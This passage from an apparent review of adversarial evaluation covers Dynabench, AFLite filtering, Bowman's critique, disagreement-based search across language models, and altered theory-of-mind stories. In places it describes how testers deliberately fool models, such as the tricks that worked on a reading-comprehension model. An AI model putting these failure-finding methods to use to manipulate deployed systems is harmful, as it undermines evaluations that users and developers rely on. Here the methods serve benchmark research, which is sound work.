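Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, put the method on an open website where researchers could run it in repeated rounds. It started with four tasks: sentence inference, reading comprehension, judging whether a review is positive, and detecting hate speech. Confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of the examples, depending on the task, which they took as clear proof that language processing was far from solved. But the people writing the examples were trying to fool the models, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues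 still consider the worst case more interesting than the average for systems in critical roles.

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe writing 100 reading-comprehension questions to fool a fixed model in a competition on Dynabench. The platform correctly credited them with fooling the model 45 times. In another ten cases, the model was wrong but the platform marked it right because its answer shared enough words with the expected one. For example, when asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the passage said he was working on a sequel to that film.

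A writer working alone needed about 26 minutes for each success. Pairs and groups of three took longer. The writers kept a list of tricks that worked, such as asking about causes and effects or phrasing a question as a five-year-old would. They also noticed that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real situations.

### Eighteen adversaries

Most of these projects used only one or two kinds of adversary, so they couldn't show how much the test depended on that choice. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite with 18 different adversary models on four datasets. SNLI and the more varied MNLI test inference, while Cosmos QA and Social IQa, which is about social situations, test common sense with multiple-choice questions. The researchers filtered only the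 test questions, using classifiers trained on separate questions, and then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. To reduce the influence of chance, they averaged over three training runs of each model and three runs of the filter.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After the test was filtered with the strongest adversary, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. The effect was smaller on the two commonsense datasets, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because the models hadn't mastered those datasets to begin with, so the classifiers found fewer easy questions to remove.

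The models' ranking depended on the adversary. Strong adversaries changed it greatly on the inference datasets, while on the commonsense datasets better models still tended to rank higher. Chance probably explains part of this variation. If all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them up several places.

Nearly every model ranked several places lower on a test filtered by its own base model than on the full test, and chance doesn't explain the drop. The exceptions were the weakest models, which already ranked too low to fall further, and no model rose. Adversarial NLI shows a similar pattern. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored about as well as guessing on the second and third rounds, while RoBERTa, the adversary in both, scored markedly lower.

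Filtering also favoured items on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each test item in SNLI and MNLI, and the majority answer counted as correct. The stronger the adversary, the less the labellers agreed on the remaining items. Agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite removed in its first pass. Phang and colleagues can't say whether the remaining items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, an item on which people split three to two is a poor counterexample. The researchers suggest asking more people about such items and testing whether models can predict how the answers divide. They didn't measure agreement on the two commonsense datasets.

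### Can such a test measure anything?

Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers behind the 18-model study, drew a stronger conclusion in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He argues that tests made up entirely of examples on which a particular system fails measure neither how models compare with one another nor how good any of them is.

Test sets built against a live model can't compare models fairly, because that model scores zero by design and similar models score low. In Adversarial NLI, a RoBERTa model trained on the first two rounds scored 91.0% on ordinary MNLI questions, and a BERT model trained on the same rounds scored 86.3%. On the third round, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 20.4% and BERT scored 33.4%. The weaker model was 13 points ahead with a score about equal to guessing.

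Bowman's argument about absolute ability is more general. If a model makes any mistakes or debatable judgments, a persistent tester can fill a whole test with them, as in the toy space of tray stories, and the model will score zero. A tester could do the same to a person, so a score of zero doesn't measure the competence of either. Bowman worries that researchers will quote such scores as proof that language models don't work, and that nobody will then take their other warnings seriously.

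The argument is convincing for tests that contain only the target's own failures. It applies less clearly to CODAH, which kept the questions that BERT got right, or to tests of a target unlike the adversary. Even in those cases, the score depends on what the writers thought would fool the adversary, and nobody knows how often such questions come up elsewhere.

Kiela and colleagues had already replied to some of these objections. They accept that adversarial collection can produce unnatural questions, and recommend combining it with ordinary data to cover both the average and the worst case. They suggest using several different models as adversaries, so that the test doesn't depend too much on one. They also recommend keeping all earlier rounds in the evaluation, so that a model can't fix a new weakness by bringing back an old one. Their main argument for repeated rounds is that writers will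 exploit any remaining weakness until retraining removes it, which in the long run should correct the biases of any particular model.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether more rounds help. They gave three groups of crowd workers the same ten passages for 20 rounds. One group wrote statements without seeing a model, another wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and the last wrote against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed checking. The researchers trained a model on each collection and compared the models on nearly 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same passages without using a model.

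After the first four rounds, the statements written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the order had reversed. The model trained on statements from the retrained-model group reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on statements written without a model. That implies roughly 79% accuracy for the second model. The fixed-model group came in between, and people scored 93.2%. Writers fooled the retrained model less often over time, but they fooled the fixed model at about the same rate throughout.

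ALBERT, a language model other than the adversary, also improved. It scored 69.1% before training on any of the statements, 83.1% after training on those written without a model, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model, and 85.8% with those written against the retrained one. The statements in the last group were also the least similar to one another, which eases the concern that a search will keep finding the same few failures. However, each one cost about twice as much, and none of the three collections gave a clear advantage on tests with other passages.

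The results support using repeated rounds to train models, which Bowman never disputed. In his slides, he calls adversarial collection promising both for training and for analysing model behaviour. Wallace and colleagues measured progress with statements that experts had written independently of any model, much as Bowman recommends for benchmarks. Bowman would use adversarial examples to identify which phenomena deserve testing, then pay careful workers to write a representative sample of them, even if that makes the test smaller.

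### What became of these tests

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) sorts items by difficulty, for example by how many earlier models fail on them. A tester who knows the original proportion of items at each level can then undo the effect of adversarial selection by reweighting the levels, as in any stratified sample. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy tray stories right and 40% of hard ones. If nine stories in ten are easy, its accuracy is 89.5%. On an adversarial test that is half hard, it scores 67.5%. The tester can recover the 89.5% by weighting the two accuracies from the harder test by the original proportions.

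Reweighting works only if the hard items in the test are a fair sample of the hard items in the original distribution. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues built such tests from image datasets, where they could draw more of the difficult pictures. Statements written to fool RoBERTa aren't sampled from any distribution, so reweighting can't turn a score on Adversarial NLI into a failure rate. Strict filtering creates a different problem. If it removes every easy item, the test can't measure how a model does on them.

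The filtered tests also didn't stay hard for long. By early 2022 a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, close to the human 94%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports this score but attributes little of it to progress in commonsense reasoning. It also notes that many of the questions that survived the filter aren't proper Winograd schemas. AFLite often deleted one question of a pair and kept the other, which removed the safeguard that changing a word reverses the answer. General-purpose models later came close too. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, given only a few examples, and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B.

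Zellers and colleagues had expected this in 2019, when they wrote that benchmarks would have to evolve along with the models. Test builders still keep items because recent models failed them, and they have to search again for each new set of models.

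## Sentence pairs on which two language models disagree

In Adversarial NLI, the people who wrote the examples had to decide on the right answer before they could tell whether they had fooled the model. A tester who compares two models can decide on the right answer later. If the models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. A program can therefore search for disagreements without an answer key, and people need to judge only the questions it finds.

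In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) applied this idea to networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. For the digits, their program started from random noise and adjusted the image until one network classified it as, say, a 7 and another as a 3, both with high confidence. If people then saw a 7 in the image, this counted against the network that had classified it as a 3. But many of the images didn't look like any digit, which counted against both networks.

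Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, extended the method to language. They asked people which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which implies an answer to the same question.

### Selecting and rewriting sentences

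The study compared nine models. The 2-gram and 3-gram models are essentially tables of how often sequences of two or three words occur. The RNN and the LSTM are older kinds of neural network that read a sentence word by word. The other five (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2) are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

Golan and colleagues began with 231,725 eight-word sentences from comments on the website Reddit. They ranked the sentences by probability separately for each model, since one model may assign lower probabilities than another across the board. For any two models A and B, the program then looked for two sentences that the models ranked in opposite ways. If r(s | m) is the rank of sentence s under model m, from 0 for the least probable to 1 for the most probable, the program minimised

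r(s₁ | A) + r(s₂ | B), with r(s₁ | B) ≥ 0.5 and r(s₂ | A) ≥ 0.5

The first sentence should have the lowest possible probability under model A but rank in the upper half under model B, and the reverse should hold for the second sentence. Nine models form 36 pairs, and the program selected ten sentence pairs for each pair of models, or 360 in all, without using any sentence twice.

One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave the higher probability to the sentence about Roche, a video game character. ELECTRA gave the higher probability to the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who judged the pair.

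Real comments cover only a small part of the possible sentences, so the researchers also had a program write new ones. It started from a real sentence n and changed one word at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 29,157 words. Each change had to lower the sentence's probability under one model as far as possible without making it less probable than n under the other:

minimise log p(s | A), with log p(s | B) ≥ log p(n | B)

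The program stopped after eight attempts in a row brought no improvement, then started again from n with the two models' roles reversed. For example, it changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is improbable under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA. With the roles reversed, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". Like the step-by-step search through the tray stories, the program relies on probabilities to determine whether a change has helped.

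### What people chose

One hundred native English speakers judged the pairs online, in ten groups of ten that each saw different pairs. Besides the 360 selected pairs, they judged 360 pairs of synthesised sentences, 720 pairs that matched a synthesised sentence with the real one it came from, and 90 pairs of randomly drawn Reddit sentences.

On the random pairs, all nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, and the differences between their scores, which Golan and colleagues show only in a graph, were not statistically significant. No model did significantly worse than a prediction based on the choices of the other people in the group, which is about the best a model could do. The random pairs alone therefore give no evidence that GPT-2 matches human judgment any better than a table of word pairs does.

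The other pairs gave a very different picture. The journal version, which Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023) published under the same title, reports how often people sided with each model against each of its eight opponents. Averaging over the opponents gives these figures:

| Model | Agreement with people on selected pairs | Agreement with people on synthesised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.8% | 77.3% |
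| RoBERTa | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| ELECTRA | 60.5% | 77.1% |
| LSTM | 57.0% | 42.0% |
| BERT | 42.5% | 63.8% |
| 3-gram | 41.4% | 31.5% |
| XLM | 37.4% | 44.0% |
| RNN | 36.4% | 21.9% |
| 2-gram | 32.9% | 18.0% |

Each column has to average 50%, because a person who agrees with one model about a pair of sentences disagrees with the other. A model's score therefore depends on which models it is compared with. If the researchers had replaced the 2-gram model with a stronger one, GPT-2's score would probably have dropped. The scores also depend on how the pairs were found, since the LSTM scores well above BERT on selected pairs and well below it on synthesised ones. None of these scores estimates how often a model departs from human judgment in ordinary text.

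Many of the selected pairs also had no clear human answer. At least nine of the ten people agreed on only 36.6% of the selected pairs, compared with 52.2% of the random pairs and 60.0% of the synthesised ones. If people split five to five on a pair, it isn't a counterexample, even though the models disagree about it.

### Why random pairs hardly separate the models

Any two models ranked the sentences in a random pair the same way 84.5% of the time on average. When they agree, they are right or wrong together, so the pair can't show which is better. The difference between their scores comes entirely from the pairs on which they disagree:

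score of A − score of B = d × (2a − 1)

GPT-2 and RoBERTa disagreed on only six of the 90 random pairs. Even if everyone had sided with GPT-2 on all six, its agreement with human judgments would have been just 6.7 points higher than RoBERTa's. The search selected ten pairs on which the two models disagreed, and people sided with GPT-2 in 51% of their judgments on those pairs. The near tie between the models therefore wasn't just a result of having too few pairs on which they disagreed.

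The search also found a flaw that the random pairs did not reveal. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA don't process text from left to right, so there is no obvious way to calculate the probability of a whole sentence. A popular method scores each piece of text given all the others and adds up the scores. On random pairs, it predicted people's choices at least as well as the slower method that Golan and colleagues had devised. They then synthesised sentences on which the two methods disagreed. Applied to RoBERTa, the popular method strongly favoured "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" over a clumsy but more natural sentence that all 30 judges chose. The models split long words into several pieces, and each piece is easy to predict from the rest of the word, so a string of long words scores well. This failure came from the scoring method, since the same network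 gave the more natural sentence the higher probability when the slower method was used.

### Errors that two models share

The search misses mistakes that both models make, because the models agree on them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had already noted this problem for images, and Golan and colleagues suggest adding other procedures to look for failures common to all models.

The share of failures that disagreements reveal depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose two models each fail on 4% of tray stories with two possible answers. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.16% of the stories, and disagreements reveal 96% of each model's failures. If three quarters of each model's failures are shared, both fail on 3% of the stories, and disagreements reveal only a quarter of each model's failures.

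Several studies have found that current models' errors overlap substantially, though mostly on subjects other than common sense. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, random errors would coincide a third of the time. The models chose the same wrong answer much more often, and in one case two closely related versions of Meta's Llama did so 97% of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Looking for disagreements between two strong models therefore tends to miss more of the questions that both get wrong.

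*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, with high confidence. The evidence is thin, since the comparison covered only 46 questions and one of the results, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

Comparing more models reveals more of the errors that two models would share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the best model failed on 9.5% of the questions and all 15 models failed on only 1.6%, so about five sixths of the best model's errors would have shown up as a disagreement with at least one other model. However, a single weak model can cause a disagreement, so people would have to check many questions that the best model had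 answered correctly.

Everyday questions can be harder to test this way. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that overlook a practical obstacle, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled 12.1% of them properly and MiniMax-M2.7 handled 8.8%, so both failed on at least 79.1%. Disagreement between these two models would therefore reveal few of the failures. The researchers selected the requests for their difficulty, so this overlap is weak evidence about everyday use.

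A weak language model can help expose errors in a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Golan and colleagues paired GPT-2, the strongest model in their study, with the 2-gram model, a simple table of word pairs. The program turned "I always cover for him and make excuses" into "We either wish for it or ourselves do". GPT-2 rated the new sentence slightly more probable than the original, while the 2-gram model rated it far less probable. All ten people chose the original. Across the ten sentences made in this way, people preferred the new version in only 22 of 100 judgments.

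### From sentences to everyday scenarios

The study is about how likely sentences are, not about objects or minds. People judged the sentence about rust more likely than the one about Roche, even though rust forms through contact with water and oxygen, and salt only speeds it up. How common a sentence is does not show whether it is true. The results also don't describe current systems. GPT-2, the best of the nine models, dates from 2019, and Golan and colleagues explain in the first version of their paper that they could not include GPT-3 because OpenAI offered only limited access. All the sentences were in English and eight words long.

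The principle is easier to apply to common-sense tests than the program is. A tester could write thousands of tray stories without answers, give them to several models, and ask people only about the stories on which the models differ. This would save the most work when comparing accurate models. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 3,700 random scenarios per model, as calculated earlier. If both models answer the same 3,700, they can disagree only where at least one of them fails, so people need to judge about 56 scenarios at most. If the tester keeps every disagreement, not just the most extreme ones, the result is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two failure rates, though not of either rate.

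Two models can also disagree for reasons other than a gap in a model's knowledge of the world. A model may change its answer when asked again, so the tester should repeat each question before counting a difference as real. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) warns that two different answers may both be acceptable. It treats disagreement as a strong sign that something needs checking and agreement as weak evidence that an answer is right.

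Researchers have recently used disagreement for several related purposes:

- *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) selects the instructions to which two chatbots respond most differently, then asks people which response is better. It also requires the instructions to be varied, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same weakness.
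- *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) adapts the approach to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.
- Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model read another's answer and measure how improbable it finds the text. They aim to catch errors that the answering model makes with confidence.
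- *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes DISCO, a method that shortens existing benchmarks by keeping the items on which models differ most. The version in that paper works from marks of right and wrong, so it needs an answer key.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, has used disagreement to choose scenarios about everyday physics or other people's beliefs. The closest evidence on current models concerns their values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules for their behaviour. Cases in which all five broke the rules were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios with high disagreement. When answers are open-ended, models can all fail in different ways, so a tester who looks for disagreement may also find some shared failures.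 This doesn't work for a question with two options, such as whether the tea spills, because models that are all wrong give the same answer.

To check for errors that both models make on such questions, the tester can also have people answer a random sample of the scenarios on which the models agree. If people find no shared errors in a sample of 300, then by the rule of three, the rate of shared errors among all the scenarios on which the models agree is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

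## Small changes to false-belief stories, made by hand

A tester can also search for counterexamples without a filter or a second model, by altering one story at a time and checking how the answer changes. The best-known search of this kind uses false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something the reader knows to be false, and the question is about that belief or the action it leads to.

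Psychologists have tested children with two kinds of false-belief story since the 1980s. In the unexpected-contents task, a container holds something its packaging doesn't suggest, such as sweets in a crayon box. A child who has seen inside must say what someone who hasn't will expect to find. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for it.

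Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave a range of language models written versions of both tasks. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 90% of them. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reports Kosinski's conclusion that the best models did about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Sam expects chocolate and, once she opens the bag, a 100% probability that she sees popcorn.

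Kosinski argued that either language models now have a theory of mind or psychologists' tests for it don't measure it.

### Eight altered stories

Ullman altered the popcorn story and a story about a cat in four ways each. Each change removes the reason for the false belief, so the right answer changes.

In one altered story, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn inside when she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

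In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark phones to say he will move the cat to a box, and John believes him. Mark moves the cat, and John comes home. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. When Ullman asked instead about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, the model gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket.

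The eight failures seem to belong to one failure region, in which the model gives the answer that would be right in the ordinary version of the story. Sampling more of Kosinski's original stories at random would not have revealed this region, because those stories all involved a false belief, so the altered stories had zero probability under that test distribution.

The model's answers also depended on trivial details. In the transparent-bag story, Ullman asked what Sam, delighted by her find, loves eating, and GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. In an earlier draft, he had reported the opposite because the story contained an accidental double space. Ullman tried more alterations than he lists, so the eight failures don't give a failure rate.

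### One failure against twenty successes

Ullman argues that twenty successes shouldn't outweigh a single failure. He compares the model to a machine that correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to credit the machine with 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it has memorised answers and never learned a general method.

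The argument assumes that a model with a real theory of mind should still succeed when a story is changed in ways that leave the principles of theory of mind intact. It also assumes that success on standard stories has simpler explanations, such as the model having read many similar stories during training.

Some invented numbers show how the premises work together. Suppose a system with a theory of mind passes 95% of standard stories, and one that relies on familiar patterns passes 90%. Twenty independent successes are only about 2.9 times as probable with a theory of mind as without one. Suppose also that the first system fails 5% of altered stories and the second fails 90%. A single failure is then 18 times as probable without a theory of mind, which makes it stronger evidence than all twenty successes. But if systems with a theory of mind fail the altered story half the time, the factor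 drops from 18 to 1.8, and the successes are the stronger evidence.

### Whether people pass

Ullman assumed that people would pass the altered stories but did not test this. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave such stories to 757 people, about 50 per story. In the standard version of one story, Lucy puts orange juice in a cupboard and leaves, and Mia moves it to the fridge. The researchers used four of Ullman's changes: they made the containers transparent, put the juice *on* them instead of *in* them, had Mia tell Lucy about the move, or asked where Mia would look.

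GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the first three. People failed on the first two, often answering that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. They did better when Mia told Lucy about the move and when the question was about Mia.

The stories with transparent containers or "on" are therefore poor counterexamples, because people don't agree on the answer that Ullman considers right. There is also a case for the other answer, since Lucy doesn't know what happened while she was away, and a reader may take the question to be about where she turns first. Strachan and colleagues point out that in these two versions she can learn the truth only after she comes back. The story in which Mia tells her beforehand is a better counterexample, because people did better on it and GPT-4 still failed.

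People's predictions about objects can be just as fragile. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. People correctly answer that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but if the soup is on the table, they often fail to answer that it gets colder. They averaged 71% over all the scenarios, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again, so carelessness doesn't explain all the errors.

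The first premise is too strong. A theory of mind may make failure on an altered story less likely, but researchers have to measure by how much for each alteration. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, now acknowledge that people also do worse on the altered stories. They add that models did significantly worse than people, so the added difficulty doesn't explain all of the models' failures.

### Cheaper explanations for success

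A model could pass Kosinski's original stories by assuming that the character is always wrong, so Kosinski later added control stories. Each of the 40 tasks then included a false-belief story and three versions in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam looks inside the bag or a cousin tells her what it contains. Kosinski also added a reversed copy of each of these four stories, swapping, for example, popcorn and chocolate. Each of the eight stories came with two questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task.

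GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the original stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies. A model that treated every character as mistaken would have solved none.

GPT-3.5's drop from 60% to 20% is weaker evidence of shallow pattern-matching than it looks, because the number of answers a model had to get right to solve a task rose from four to 16. If a model is equally likely to get each answer wrong, independently of the others, a 60% chance of getting four right implies only a 13% chance of getting 16 right. The score could therefore have fallen this far even if the control stories were no harder than the rest. The strict scoring may also understate how well GPT-4 did on individual questions. It solved 75% of the tasks, but it could have answered as many as 630 of the 640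 questions correctly.

Kosinski also replied to Ullman directly, arguing that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks and that a few failures don't show how many tasks a model can solve or how common its failures are. He is right about prevalence, but Ullman's claim was about how the model arrives at its answers, and a larger test later found the same failure. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that Shapira and colleagues made the containers transparent in a whole set of Kosinski's stories, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% correctly.

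The second premise thus fits GPT-3.5's success on the original stories better than GPT-4's success on the controls. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that a system relying on familiar patterns passes each control story only half the time. Four successes on control stories would then be 13 times as probable with a theory of mind as without one. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) still want more controls to rule out other explanations, such as associative learning. They cite Morgan's Canon, a rule from the study of animals that recommends explaining behaviour by simpler mental faculties where possible, though they note that the rule may itself lack justification.

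### Adding one inference at a time

Kosinski offered another explanation for the failures. GPT-3.5 may not have understood transparency, just as children may miss a question on an intelligence test because they have never heard of a regatta. Pi and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call SCALPEL.

In the researchers' basic story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. To answer correctly, a reader must infer that people can see through the container, that Anna looks at it when she reads the label, and that she recognises what she sees. The researchers added these inferences to the story one at a time. If adding one raises the score, the model was probably not making that inference on its own.

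They used 14 scenarios and asked each one 20 times in every version, so each figure below comes from 280 answers.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
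| She recognises what the label says instead | not tested | 27% |
| She visualises what is inside instead | not tested | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so in the basic story both models systematically favoured the label. The last two versions test whether GPT-4 improved merely because the story was longer or mentioned something going on in Anna's mind. Each raised its score, but much less than the statement that she recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what it holds.

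One can dispute whether this is a gap in the models' grasp of physics or of psychology. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute many of the errors to limits in how the models represent the world, rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. They suggest that the inference is hard for a model trained only on language, with no visual experience of transparent bags.

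The results fit a psychological gap better. Spelling out the physical facts about the container made no difference. Scores rose only when the researchers added something about Anna, and working out what people learn from looking is part of folk psychology. The gap is narrow, though, because once the story included Anna's recognition of the contents, GPT-4 could usually work out from her delight what she loves eating.

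The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4 was unable to connect looking with knowing. It may have had that ability but given more weight to the label. The decisive sentence also nearly states what Anna knows, so it leaves the model little to infer. GPT-3.5 scored only 54% even with this help, which suggests that it had other problems too.

### Matching the answer or the computation

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. It can mean giving the same answers as people, or it can mean reaching those answers by the same computation people use to infer someone's mental state from their actions. Most positive findings, including Kosinski's, concern the answers, while Ullman meant the altered stories as evidence about the computation.

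Hu and colleagues prefer to test a model's computation, since no list of behaviours can be complete. But a wrong answer may come from the extra demands of an altered story, such as reasoning about transparency. They recommend that testers state these demands, add controls for them, and measure how well people do.

Right answers can also mislead, because if a company keeps training its model on published failures, the model may pass those stories without reasoning any differently. Hu and colleagues compare this to adding an entry to a multiplication table every time it fails. Ullman had the same worry in 2023 and deliberately published no program for generating altered stories, although other researchers have since automated the writing of belief stories.

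Evidence from inside the models suggests that they could solve false-belief stories by some means other than memorising them or having a special faculty for reading minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared with photographs that no longer match the scene they show, which involve nobody's perspective, and in tasks that use no natural language.

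Such a mechanism takes less computation than a theory of mind but is more general than a memorised story. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model also uses computations specific to beliefs. People may not always use an abstract theory either. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that everyday reasoning in both people and language models relies heavily on pattern-matching. If so, finding that a model matches patterns doesn't by itself show that it reasons differently from people.

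### The same alterations in newer models

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, rewrote Ullman's alterations with new characters and objects, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. They wrote one story for each alteration and gave points for both the answer and the reasoning behind it. The table sets the results for two models beside GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's stories and the findings of Strachan and colleagues on people. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote out its reasoning before answering, as did GPT-5.

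| Change to the story | GPT-3.5: probability of wrong answer | People | Claude: share of points | GPT-5: share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a false label | 95% | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Character can't read | 98% | not tested | 100% | 50% |
| Friend reveals the contents | 97% | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Character packed and labelled the container | 87% | not tested | 100% | 75% |
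| Object moved between transparent containers | 94% | failed | 0% | 50% |
| Object moved from *on* one thing to *on* another | 97% | failed | 0% | 0% |
| Character hears about the move | 97% | did better | 100% | 100% |
| Question about the person who moved the object | 99% | did better | not reported | not reported |

Most of the failures from 2023 have disappeared. The two that remain in both models are the ones people also failed. In the story with "on", Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that readers must picture the scene to see why this is wrong. They also left out Ullman's sentence about the character looking around the room, which makes Claude's answer easier to defend.

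GPT-5's low score for the character who can't read is also weak evidence of a gap. The model lost those points on a question about which way a driver will turn at a road sign he can't read, and the story gives no reason to expect one direction over the other.

Writing out its reasoning could change Claude's answer. In one story, Jake packs toys into a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had the necessary knowledge but did not use it reliably.

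Other studies also found large differences between models. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned nearly 100% to the container that matched the character's false belief, while GPT-4o averaged only 43% in one condition. In other conditions, GPT-4o sometimes followed the container's original position after the containers had swapped places, an error in state tracking.

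*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tests 28 models in a game where they had to choose an action based on what a teammate believed about a container. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. A model that can describe someone's false belief may therefore still fail to take it into account when choosing an action.

Ullman's conclusion that GPT-3.5 had no robust theory of mind still looks right, but the failures it was based on are now poor evidence that newer models lack one. Ullman expected later models to pass such tests and argued that even then it would be reasonable to doubt that they had a theory of mind. That position is consistent, but it means that no number of right answers could settle the question, so settling it would take evidence about how the models compute their answers.

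The newer results also provide little basis for confidence. Claude earned full points on five new stories, one for each of five alterations. Even if de Haan and colleagues had drawn those five at random from all such stories, full points on all of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

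## A program that searches for hard belief stories

Ullman wrote his altered stories one at a time and worked out the right answers himself. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated both steps with a program called ExploreToM. It assembles stories about people who move objects and talk to each other, computes what each of them believes, and asks a language model questions. The program uses the model's mistakes to select which stories to develop further.

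The slowest part of searches like Adversarial NLI was having people check every apparent error. A program that computes the right answers can work through thousands of stories without a human reader.

### Computing who knows what

The stories consist of a small set of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, put an object in a container, carry it to another room, or change it in some other way, such as by salting an apple. They can tell each other about these changes or chat about a topic, either privately or in front of everyone in the room. A language model suggests names, rooms, objects and containers that go together, but it is not used to compute the answers.

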